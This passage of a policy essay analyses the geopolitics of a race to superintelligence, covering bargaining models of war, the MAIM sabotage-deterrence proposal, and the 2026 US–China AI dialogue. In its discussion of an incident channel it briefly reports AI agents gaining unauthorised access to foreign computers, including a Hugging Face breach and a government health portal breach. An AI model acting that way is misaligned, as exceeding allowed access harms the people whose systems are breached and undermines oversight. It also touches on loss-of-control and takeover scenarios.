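Here D is how much the rising state's chance of winning a war is about to increase, and d is the fraction of the total value that war would destroy. If war destroys 30 per cent, the declining state will attack to prevent a rise of more than about 43 percentage points. A state certain of a 60-point rise would attack. If it saw an even chance of that rise and otherwise no change, the expected rise would be 30 points and it would not attack. American restraint might therefore prevent a war without removing all of a rival's fear. Verification could help by confirming specific limits on what the United States was building, but it couldn't show what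 a future president would do with a decisive advantage.

### Would a lead be decisive?

The value of winning depends on whether the winner would gain more than a temporary lead. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes the case made by people who think it would. They argue that AI that can do almost any job would speed up economic growth and scientific research, and that its owner could turn those gains into military power. It might also find an enemy's nuclear submarines and missiles, so that the enemy could no longer rely on retaliation. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay reportedly influenced American officials, wrote that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military advantage".

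The case is strongest if AI systems take over AI research. Each generation could then help design a better one, and a small lead could grow quickly. For example, if automation made research ten times faster, a country six months ahead could complete what would have been five years of research at the old pace before its rival automated its own. Researchers disagree about whether such growth would continue or soon slow as improvements became harder to find.

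Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner could keep a large enough lead. AI may improve gradually, in which case a one-step lead would not be enough to defeat a rival, and the winner might need to be many steps ahead. Catching up also tends to be easier than leading, since a laggard can copy methods and train its own models on answers from the leader's models. The laggard's spies might also steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that most AI companies reach only the second or third of five levels of security against such theft. Military power also depends on large numbers of weapons such as drones, which factories take time to build even if AI designs them quickly. A threatened rival might also resort to sabotage or military strikes.

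These are good reasons to doubt that every lead would be decisive, but several are weaker if progress becomes very fast. Gradual improvement does little to protect a laggard if the leader takes dozens of small steps in a few months. A stolen model is less useful to a country with too few chips to run it, and the leader may improve its security once it understands what is at stake. The argument about factories seems stronger, since even excellent designs take materials, machines and time to build. But it would matter less if the decisive weapon were a cyberattack.

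The less decisive a lead would be, the less reason states have to race and the more reason they have to accept a halt. In Roussel and colleagues' model, evenly matched states become willing to pause together once the harm from a catastrophe reaches about 0.76 times the value of a safe win. That threshold assumes the loser gets nothing, and it falls to about 0.23 if the loser keeps 30 per cent of what the winner gets.

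Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the case for racing as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each side gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. They then lower the value of a mutual race to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe. Racing is still each side's best choice whatever the other does, but both now gain more from agreeing not to race. Verification could help in both versions, because each side prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race. However, both versions assign the two sides the same payoffs. A country that thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning may value a mutual race at more than 3, in which case it prefers the race to an equal halt and is in Deadlock.

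### How governments judge the danger

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are taking the danger of uncontrolled AI more seriously. In 2023, hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Later that year the Biden administration ordered AI developers to share safety test results with the government, and 28 countries signed a declaration in Britain that mentioned catastrophic risks. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes, and by May 2024 ten countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of them. A 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute found that 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable.

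This shows that officials were paying attention to AI safety, but governments can test models and fund research without being willing to stop development. President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, and that July his administration published an AI Action Plan with "Winning the Race" in its title. In 2024 a congressional commission on China had already recommended a programme to acquire human-level AI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Critics of a moratorium pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba. In September 2025, a month before the Future of Life Institute called for a ban, Alibaba had announced a path to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. A company's plans are weak evidence of what Beijing would accept in a treaty, but they help explain why Americans might not want to stop alone.

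Experts' warnings do not settle what governments should believe either. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38 per cent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10 per cent or more, while most put it lower. Officials who want to race can point to the majority, and those who want a halt can reply that no government would approve a nuclear plant if more than a third of engineers saw that level of risk.

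Evidence about danger does most to make an equal halt acceptable when it persuades the country that expects to win. In the example with odds of 80 and 20 per cent, a leader that thinks the risk of catastrophe is 2 per cent demands about 0.76 to stop. If new evidence raises its estimate to 20 per cent, its demand falls to 0.44 and it will accept an equal halt. The same evidence reduces the laggard's demand from about 0.18 to slightly below zero, but the laggard would have accepted an equal halt anyway.

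*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it and little concrete evidence. This would make them less likely to start a war to stop a rival from getting it, but also more likely to underestimate the danger of losing control of AI. Even so, they might risk nuclear war rather than accept a rival's decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. According to the paper, this is especially likely if a rival's AI systems are visibly improving themselves very quickly.

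Such evidence could push governments in opposite directions. A government that concluded superintelligence was powerful and impossible to control would have a strong reason to accept a halt. One that concluded it was powerful but controllable would have more reason to race if it was ahead and to consider war if it was behind.

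## Threats of sabotage in place of an agreement

A country that expects to win the race to superintelligence may refuse an equal halt, but its rivals can try to change its mind by making racing less attractive. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that powerful states would do this by threatening to disable any project that could give one of them sole control of superintelligence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

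### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that when one state is close to building a superintelligence, its rivals have a reason to stop the project before it succeeds, because they are in danger whether or not that state keeps control of the system. A state that expects this should not make an open bid for dominance. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

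Rivals could begin with spying, then move to secret operations that spoil a training run, open cyberattacks and, as a late step, physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to tell each other about this escalation ladder in advance, which should reduce the risk that a small attack accidentally grows into a war. They would also put data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people. They deny that they are advocating attacks, and think the race itself creates the threat of sabotage.

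The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side could gain by attacking first because the other could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM, the attack comes before the danger has fully appeared. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr objects that this reverses the nuclear logic, because peace in the Cold War depended on neither side being able to carry out a successful first strike.

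Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the nuclear parallel was only a teaching aid. They instead compare MAIM to American action to stop Iran's nuclear programme. This kind of sabotage doesn't depend on proving who did it, since the project stops either way. The reply answers the objection, but the new comparison is less encouraging because Israel and the United States did bomb Iran, while the nuclear powers never carried out their main threat against each other.

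The simplest version of MAIM needs no treaty, because each state relies on its own spies and hackers. Hendrycks and Khoja think a more stable version would add verification, including checks on chip locations and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. They expect deterrence to give states a reason to accept these measures, and they hope deterrence will hold for some years while states build a system they can verify.

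### How a threat changes a preference

The leader in the earlier example expected 0.62 from an unrestricted race and refused a halt worth 0.5. Suppose a rival now threatens sabotage that would leave the leader with 0.3. (These numbers are invented and don't come from Hendrycks and colleagues.) If the leader puts the chance of sabotage at s, it expects

0.62(1 − s) + 0.3s = 0.62 − 0.32s

from racing. This is less than 0.5 when s is more than 37.5 per cent. The halt is worth no more than before, but the leader now prefers it, because the threat has lowered its reservation value.

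More generally, let R be what the leader expects from racing without interference, M what it expects after sabotage, and A what it gets from the agreement. It prefers the agreement when

s > (R − A)/(R − M)

| Value of the agreement | Value after sabotage | Chance of sabotage needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | more than 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | more than 37.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | more than 55% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 or more | no chance is enough |
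| 0.56 | 0.3 | more than 19% |

In March 2025, Mazarr, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller of RAND argued that a state that halts its AI programme loses about as much as one whose rivals sabotage it. That puts the leader in the fourth row, where it may as well race and hope that no attack comes. The objection is strong against a bare demand to stop, but weaker if the leader keeps some permitted uses of AI or receives compensation, as the last row shows.

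The leader also has to believe that accepting the halt will keep it safe. Suppose that if it halts, it still faces a 20 per cent chance of sabotage by mistake, which would also leave it with 0.3. The halt is then worth only 0.46, and the threat deters racing only if the chance of sabotage when the leader races exceeds 50 per cent. If the rival cannot tell compliance from racing at all, the chance of sabotage is the same in both cases, and the leader does better by racing unless sabotage is certain. A threat of sabotage therefore depends on good monitoring as much as a treaty does.

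### Whether rivals can see a project in time

A threat of sabotage succeeds only if the rival notices the project, decides to act and disables it. If the leader gives each of these steps a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all three is about 34 per cent. That is below the 37.5 per cent needed, so moderate doubts at every step can make the threat fail.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in a magazine that Hendrycks edits, raises the most detailed doubts about the first step. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter more and leave little for them to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that needed much less computing infrastructure than its American competitors. Work on advanced AI is also spread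 over at least a dozen laboratories in the United States alone, some with several sites.

A rival that sees too little may miss a real bid for dominance or suspect one that doesn't exist. In the commentary's hypothetical example, American analysts notice China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is actually preparing a national cloud service. Spying can make matters worse, because an agent who learns how far a project has advanced may also steal its findings. The state being spied on then has a reason to hide everything, as in Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security.

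Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is true, but a state that has promised to attack on a warning has more to lose from a false alarm. Their better answer is to watch for one activity, an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems design their successors with no people doing the research. They consider this a clear reason for sabotage, and say that by most projections it would take months or years to produce superintelligence. David Abecassis, who also worked on the draft halt agreement, thinks it might take only days or weeks.

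If he is right, a rival would have to act on an earlier, more ambiguous sign. Mazarr doubts that there will be a clear moment. He expects superintelligence to arrive through a thousand small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single step would justify a war. Hendrycks and Khoja accept some vagueness. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't said exactly how bad the attack would have to be, and nobody has tested them. But everyone would notice if the power grid failed, while an AI company could fully automate its research without any outward sign.

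### Whether sabotage would work and stay limited

Hendrycks and Khoja have good reasons to think advanced AI projects are vulnerable today. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that developers can't easily bury them. Security at most laboratories is poor. The supply chain for the best chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. A country could fix these weaknesses, but doing so would divert money and time from the AI race.

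Mazarr thinks that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A rival might still delay one training run by damaging a single site or corrupting a model, but permanently stopping a national programme would take far more.

Iran's experience suggests that it is hard to achieve a lasting effect through sabotage. In the late 2000s, the malicious software Stuxnet destroyed a significant share of Iran's uranium centrifuges, and the nuclear programme slowed but continued. In the example, sabotage that delays the leader by a few months might leave it with 0.55 instead of 0.3. The leader would then reject a halt worth 0.5 even if sabotage were certain.

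In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Mueller points out that small sabotage operations are easier to hide and therefore harder to deter, but usually achieve less. A larger attack would do more damage but carry a greater risk of war. Retaliation in kind may not deter the saboteur, because a state that is losing the race might gladly accept damage to its own weaker programme in return for crippling its rival's stronger one.

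### Whether the threat is believable

The laggard in the earlier example expected 0.08 from racing. Suppose that sabotaging the leader would raise this to 0.25 if the attack stayed limited, but that a war would cost it 1. If w is the chance of war, sabotage is the better choice when

0.25(1 − w) − w > 0.08

or when w is less than about 14 per cent. A leader that thinks its rival sees a greater risk than this has no reason to believe the threat.

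The answer changes if losing the race means being dominated. If the laggard values losing at −0.5 instead of 0, its expected payoff from racing is −0.28, and it will attack as long as the chance of war is below about 42 per cent. The argument of Hendrycks and colleagues depends on the fear of domination. They think a state with sole control of superintelligence could develop weapons so quickly that it might defeat even a nuclear-armed rival.

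Fearon, in his chapter of the collection, concludes that AGI would give its owner only limited power to coerce a state like China or the United States. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy or block nearly all of its weapons in one attempt, using a plan the attacker could never test in real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect important systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, likewise expects that states could protect their nuclear forces well enough to retaliate.

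If governments come to share this view, they will have less to fear from losing, so the threat of sabotage will be less believable. They will also need the threat less, because the front-runner would demand less in exchange for stopping. Mueller cautions that leaders will act on what they believe AI can do, even if they are wrong. He also thinks China might not want to sabotage American projects at all. It could let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, then steal or copy the results and try to put them to better use.

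A government can make its threat more believable by naming exactly what would trigger an attack. Mueller notes that this also shows the rival how far it can safely go, and that leaders dislike committing themselves in advance. Hendrycks and Khoja propose starting with vague warnings and clarifying them through continuing talks. If talks fail, a small act of sabotage could show the rival that it has gone too far. That might persuade the rival or start the conflict the threat was supposed to prevent.

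### Whether the threat invites a first strike

A leader that believes the threat can also respond by attacking the country that made it. Suppose the leader thinks sabotage is 60 per cent likely if it races. It then values racing at 0.43 and would accept a halt worth 0.5. But if a strike on its rival's cyber forces and missiles could cut the chance of sabotage to 10 per cent, racing would be worth 0.59, minus whatever the leader lost by striking. If that loss were less than about 0.09, the leader would prefer striking and racing to the halt, and the threat would have made it more aggressive but no more willing to agree.

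The rival can see this and may decide to act sooner. AI Frontiers describes a spiral in which each side plans to attack first because it expects the other to attack once it suspects a breakthrough. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also pointed out that a state might be able to prevent an attack if it reached superintelligence first, which would give it a reason to rush the final stage of development.

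Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states will be tempted to attack rival projects anyway, and that agreed steps, talks and inspections would make early attacks less likely. They also advise states not to protect their AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. Rivals would then keep the option of small-scale sabotage and have less reason to start a war while they still could. The critics prefer the opposite policy. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and to disperse and defend their systems so that an attack would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend resilience, along with ways to counter new military uses of AI.

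Resilience may prevent a war, but it gives the leader no reason to accept a halt, because a leader that cannot be sabotaged still expects its full 0.62 from racing. Frelinger and Mueller say that their strategy is not meant to restrict the pace of AI progress. MAIM does try to slow the race, but it leaves both sides exposed to attack.

### Compensation, sanctions and exclusion

Compensation makes the agreement more valuable to the leader without changing the race. In the example, the leader needs at least 0.12 more than an equal share, and the laggard can easily give up that much. Compensation also makes threats more effective, since a concession worth 0.06 halves the chance of sabotage needed to persuade the leader, from 37.5 to about 19 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues include such a reward in their plan, which could end with states jointly supervising the development of superintelligence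 and sharing its benefits.

As in Powell's model, the leader may not be able to rely on being paid later. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue over time and stop if the recipient misbehaves. Such rewards give the leader a reason to comply, but they don't oblige the payer to keep paying.

Sanctions make racing less attractive. If they lower its value to the leader by more than 0.12, the leader will prefer the equal halt. But they must end when the leader complies, because sanctions that continue after an agreement lower the value of agreeing and of racing by the same amount and so don't change its choice. Saddam Hussein came to believe roughly this about the sanctions on Iraq. Relief from sanctions did help persuade Iran to limit its enrichment in 2015. But Iran was much weaker than the countries that imposed them, and a large economy with its own banks, suppliers and allies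 could endure far more. The United States would be especially hard to sanction because much of the world's trade depends on the dollar.

A coalition that keeps AI chips from outsiders can change both values at once, because outsiders become less likely to win the race and members gain access to the chips. In the example, the leader accepts an equal halt if exclusion cuts its chance of winning from 80 per cent to below about 67 per cent. The draft halt agreement relies partly on this method.

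In the RAND collection, Vaynman and Volpe propose a different coalition, an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Members would adopt standards that make military AI easy to tell from civilian AI, for example by using separate hardware for each, but the cartel would not limit how capable AI could become. Companies would join to sell to governments at better prices, avoid losing valuable markets and get public help with the cost of compliance. These rewards could work well on a company that wants customers but would have little effect on a government that expects superintelligence to make it dominant.

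A coalition cannot cut off a country whose companies design the chips, or one that already has enough of them. Exclusion may also take years to have much effect, and a country that sees its chances shrinking may decide to fight before they shrink further. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that started a disastrous war out of desperation. The United States had cut off Japan's oil supply that summer.

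| Method | What it changes | Limit against a party that accepts any cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat of sabotage | Lowers the value of racing | Carrying it out may delay the project, but the party will start again |
| Compensation | Raises the value of agreement | The party may take the payment and race in secret |
| Sanctions | Lower the value of racing | The party will race with fewer resources |
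| Exclusion from chips | Lowers the value of racing and raises the value of joining | The party will use the chips it has and try to make or smuggle more |

A party willing to accept any loss prefers even a sabotaged race to every halt on offer, so none of these methods can persuade it. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that a state would behave this way if it expected a strong response. They argue that sabotage would still be useful if one did, because the state would have to spend resources on protecting its project, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. Rivals could then consider what Hendrycks and Khoja call "sober next steps". The rivals would by then be trying to stop the project by force, and a leader who wanted a war, like those considered in the German case, might welcome the excuse.

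## The US–China AI dialogue of 2026: working out what each side prefers

Inspections, payments and threats each work on a different kind of reluctant government, so negotiators need to know which kind they are dealing with. In 2026 the United States and China reopened official talks on AI. By late November the talks had produced no limits on AI and nothing to verify. They gave outsiders some evidence about what each government wants, but most of it fits more than one explanation.

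### What the two governments agreed

The talks grew out of President Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Afterwards a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the two presidents had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). An earlier meeting of officials, in Geneva in 2024, had stalled. Later that year Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that people must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons, but TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that little further cooperation followed.

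*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that officials held a first round of talks in September. Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own account of the results. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
| --- | --- | --- |
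| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| Limits on AI, or verification | None | None |

Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence", and the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported, and kept writing "AI". The difference is harmless while neither side's text limits anything. But a treaty that capped training runs would need a single definition of a training run, and if the two sides politely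 disagreed over the wording, each could believe it had signed a different cap.

Neither government has defined an "incident", and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) says it is unclear what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, suggested to VOA, the American government broadcaster, that one likely trigger would be an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) gaining unauthorised access to computers in the other country. In recent examples, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Triolo thinks both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, then agree how serious one must be before they notify each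 other.

A channel like this could stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not show whether either country was complying with limits on AI, because the two have set none.

### What followed in November

On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said Trump and Xi's next meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

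Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls. To stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres, it required licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempted American companies. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that Beijing warned of countermeasures. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

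Bessent announced the main result on television the next day. He said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The Chinese account was more general. Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump their countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement released after the meeting contained the agreement Bessent described.

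The agreement would also be very hard to verify. From a distance, a strike approved by an officer looks the same as one launched by software alone, and an officer who approves every recommendation within seconds is only nominally involved. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, more than a week later, neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

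Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would also set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China, but finds no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, so in a loose sense the exchange due in November took place. It is less clear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue. VOA's and KJZZ's reports on the summit mention neither such a session nor a working incident channel. The two presidents were next due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

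### Four explanations for staying away from limits

Nothing in the published texts suggests that either government proposed a limit on training, so strictly speaking neither refused one. But both have avoided limits, which a government might do for at least four reasons.

| Reason | Conduct to expect |
| --- | --- |
| It prefers to race | It turns down every version of a limit, even one that favours it, and joins only talks that cost it little |
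| It distrusts the other side | It asks how anyone would catch a cheat, and becomes more willing as monitoring improves |
| It fears what inspectors would see | It accepts limits in principle but resists access, especially to military sites |
| It wants better terms | It makes counter-offers, links AI to other disputes and moves when the price changes |

American statements mostly sound like a preference for racing. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) quotes Bessent as saying of the lead over China, "We must stay ahead", and Trump as saying that "whoever wins SI wins". In Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, had written after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

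Yet on the same trip Trump said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", provided they didn't destroy trillions of dollars of value. He may have been telling different audiences what they wanted to hear. Or he may be willing to accept some limits if they don't cost too much, in which case he objects to the terms.

Export controls are just as ambiguous. A government that wanted to win the race would keep chips from its rival, and so would one that wanted a treaty but expected China to cheat, since a country with fewer chips can do less in secret. A government might also impose controls to trade them away later. Trump gave this last explanation some support when he suggested that the United States could sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

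His cabinet was also divided. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured selling chips to China, while Bessent was more hawkish. A new control may therefore reflect which official won an argument in Washington, and a different official might win the next one.

Chinese officials speak much more warmly about international governance. In 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai, and in July 2026 it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference there, according to Asia Times (2026). A policy text published by Fudan University quotes Xi as saying that AI must remain under human control "at all times". Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’* reports that Xi told Trump in Washington that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other.

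A government would say these things if it feared AI, but also if it was behind, like the laggard in the earlier example of a halt. China may also prefer a global body because it would have many partners there. If the United States stopped "guarding against" China, it would presumably sell China more chips.

These explanations predict different behaviour if China catches up. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If China wants equal limits only because it is behind, its interest should fade as the gap closes. If it is worried about losing control of AI, its interest should depend much less on the gap. Some Chinese experts do have that worry, though they don't set government policy. A paper summarised by aisafetychina, a newsletter, warns that loss of control could cause nuclear,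 biological and financial crises, and argues that only China and the United States can lead an effective global response.

China's chip purchases are also hard to interpret. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they could buy under licence, because they were trying to develop their own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China would want its own supply if it were determined to race, but also if it merely expected Washington to cut it off.

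Neither government has publicly offered or demanded inspections, so there is very little evidence about whether either fears them. Both have secrets to protect. VOA reports that Trump does not want to share America's technological lead with China, and Triolo expects even the incident channel to last only if it protects sensitive information.

### Talks that are useful without a deal

Taking part in talks is as hard to interpret as avoiding limits. In *How Nations Negotiate* (1964), Fred Iklé pointed out that governments sometimes negotiate for side effects, meaning benefits of the talks that don't depend on an agreement. Talks can buy time, reveal what the other side knows or fears, and make a government look reasonable to the public. A government in Deadlock may therefore attend every session.

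China may have wanted delay. After the May summit, CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) judged that Beijing was trying to buy time and forestall new American tariffs and export controls. This partly worked. The two countries extended their trade truce to January 2027, and American media reported that Trump had put off tougher chip limits. "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there," he said. But the Commerce Department's new rule took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, and Xi met Trump anyway. That is weak evidence that China wanted more from the relationship than to postpone that rule, although it could still hope to postpone others.

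Both governments also had audiences to think about. An article from People's Daily Online, translated by East View Press, accused American institutions, companies and politicians of smearing China's AI industry and obstructing cooperation after the two presidents agreed to talk. Chinese commentators told their readers that Washington had sought the talks because it feared losing its lead. Trump announced his guardrails after technology outages in the United States had led him to replace the White House cyber director.

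Exchanging testing methods would teach each country something about safety, but it would also give each one intelligence on what its rival can and cannot measure.

None of this proves that either government was insincere, since a government can both want an agreement and enjoy the side effects of negotiating it. Motives can also change, as they did between Perle's zero-missile proposal and the INF Treaty.

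A government that wants the talks but not the agreement can keep raising the standard of proof. It asks for declarations, then sensors to confirm them, then staff interviews, then access to military sites. Each request may sound reasonable, but the other side eventually refuses one and takes the blame.

The same thing can happen without bad faith. If a government that wants the deal has an 80% chance of agreeing to each new request, it has only about a 33% chance of agreeing to five in a row (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A refusal at the fifth request is therefore weak evidence about whether it wanted the deal at the start. The history of the requests may be more revealing. A government that is really worried about cheating should be able to say before the talks begin what evidence would satisfy it, and should stop asking once it has that evidence. It may have good reasons to ask for more if the technology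 changes, but it can explain them.

### Do rivals have to want the same kind of stability?

Some analysts think they already know what America's rivals want, so they consider this close reading of motives unnecessary. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025), a former deputy under secretary of defence, argues that meaningful nuclear arms control with China or Russia is impossible.

Trachtenberg argues that the United States wants to preserve the existing world order, and that this is what Americans mean by "stability". China and Russia, he argues, want to replace that order with one in which the United States is no longer the leading power. They are building up their nuclear forces to help do this, so they will not trade those forces for a stability they oppose. He also cites the strategist Colin Gray's remark that arms control works best when it is needed least. The United States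 could easily reach agreements with Britain or France, but doesn't need any.

He cites past treaties as evidence. The Soviet Union cheated on several, and its greatest build-up of missiles suited to destroying American forces came after the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Russia later violated the INF Treaty. He thinks American officials kept expecting restraint in return for restraint because they assumed their opponents shared their goals.

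Trachtenberg is right that greater transparency won't win over a government that objects to the world order itself. But Fearon showed that agreement can be possible even between two states that want opposite things. To prove that no deal exists, Trachtenberg would have to show that Beijing and Moscow expect more from an unrestricted arms race than from any feasible terms. His evidence shows that they are hostile and ambitious, which makes such a preference more likely, but he does not compare what they expect from a race with what a deal could offer them.

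The Cold War record is also more mixed than Trachtenberg suggests. The arms limits of 1972 restricted missile defences and the number of launchers, but not the number of warheads on each missile, and much of the later build-up came from adding warheads. The INF Treaty did rid two hostile governments of a whole class of missiles, and the United States accused Russia of breaking it only more than twenty years later. Trachtenberg quotes Rose Gottemoeller, who disagrees with him and who led the American negotiators of New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons. She wants parallel talks with Russia and China to avoid an arms race.

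Trachtenberg's argument fits AI less well than nuclear weapons. A state that hopes to dominate the world has a strong interest in controlling its own AI systems, and it gains nothing if an accident shuts down hospitals in both countries. He also assumes that the United States is the party that wants restraint, but in the 2026 talks it was American officials who insisted on winning and rejected global governance.

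He does support regular communication, although he expects it to reveal more disagreements than it resolves and warns against turning it into a negotiation. The September 2026 arrangement, with its exchange of views and incident channel, is close to what he would allow. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who sees more value in the talks, also thinks an AI arms control treaty is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

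### Tests that could separate the explanations

An offer is informative only if governments with different preferences would answer it differently. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that a government prefers racing to any limit. Negotiators propose a small step, such as a monthly call between technical staff. Suppose a government that prefers racing would accept 60 per cent of the time, and any other government 80 per cent of the time. If the government accepts, the analyst should lower that estimate only to 20 per cent.

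Now suppose that the negotiators make a better offer, with generous terms and monitoring that reveals few secrets. A government that prefers racing would accept it 10 per cent of the time, and any other government 70 per cent. Acceptance should lower the estimated chance that the government prefers racing to about 5 per cent. Refusal should raise it to 50 per cent, which leaves an even chance that the government refused for another reason. All these numbers are invented.

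The two governments could begin with small reciprocal steps through the incident channel. One could report an accident that the other would probably never have discovered, then see whether it later received a similar report. Such a report would show that the government sending it can make its companies report to it and will accept some embarrassment to keep a promise. If no report came, the reason would be unclear, because there may have been nothing to report. Reassurance theory predicts that a step will reveal more only if it requires a sacrifice that a government bent on racing would not want to make. For instance, each country might announce one large training run in advance. But a government that announced one run might still reject a cap on all of them.

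**Intrusive access on equal terms.** One government could invite the other's inspectors into a data centre of their choice, in return for the same right. If the other government accepted and let the inspectors do their work, fear of exposing its secrets is very unlikely to be its main objection to an agreement. A refusal could reflect that fear, but it could also mean that the government preferred to race or had a secret project. Negotiators could then offer narrower access, perhaps using sensors on the power supply instead of inspectors. If the government accepted the sensors, it had probably refused the inspections to protect its secrets.

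Equal access carries different risks for each side. The leader has more valuable methods to lose, while the country behind may have weaknesses to hide, as Soviet generals did in 1986. An offer of equal access can also be a bluff, or a promise that the government making it could not keep, like the American "anytime, anywhere" proposal in the INF talks. An offer is more believable if the government making it has already prepared its own sites for visitors.

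Engineers from both countries could build a small cluster on neutral ground for joint technical trials, in which one team would try to hide a training run and the other would try to find it. If the monitoring failed, a government's objection that cheating could not be detected would have been fair. Distrust would seem less likely to be its real reason if it kept objecting after the monitoring had worked. Even after a clear success, leaders would have to decide how much risk to accept, which Gallagher found to be a political judgement in nuclear verification. A government might also join a trial just to learn how to evade detection or to delay a decision, so the two sides should fix an end date and agree what they will publish.

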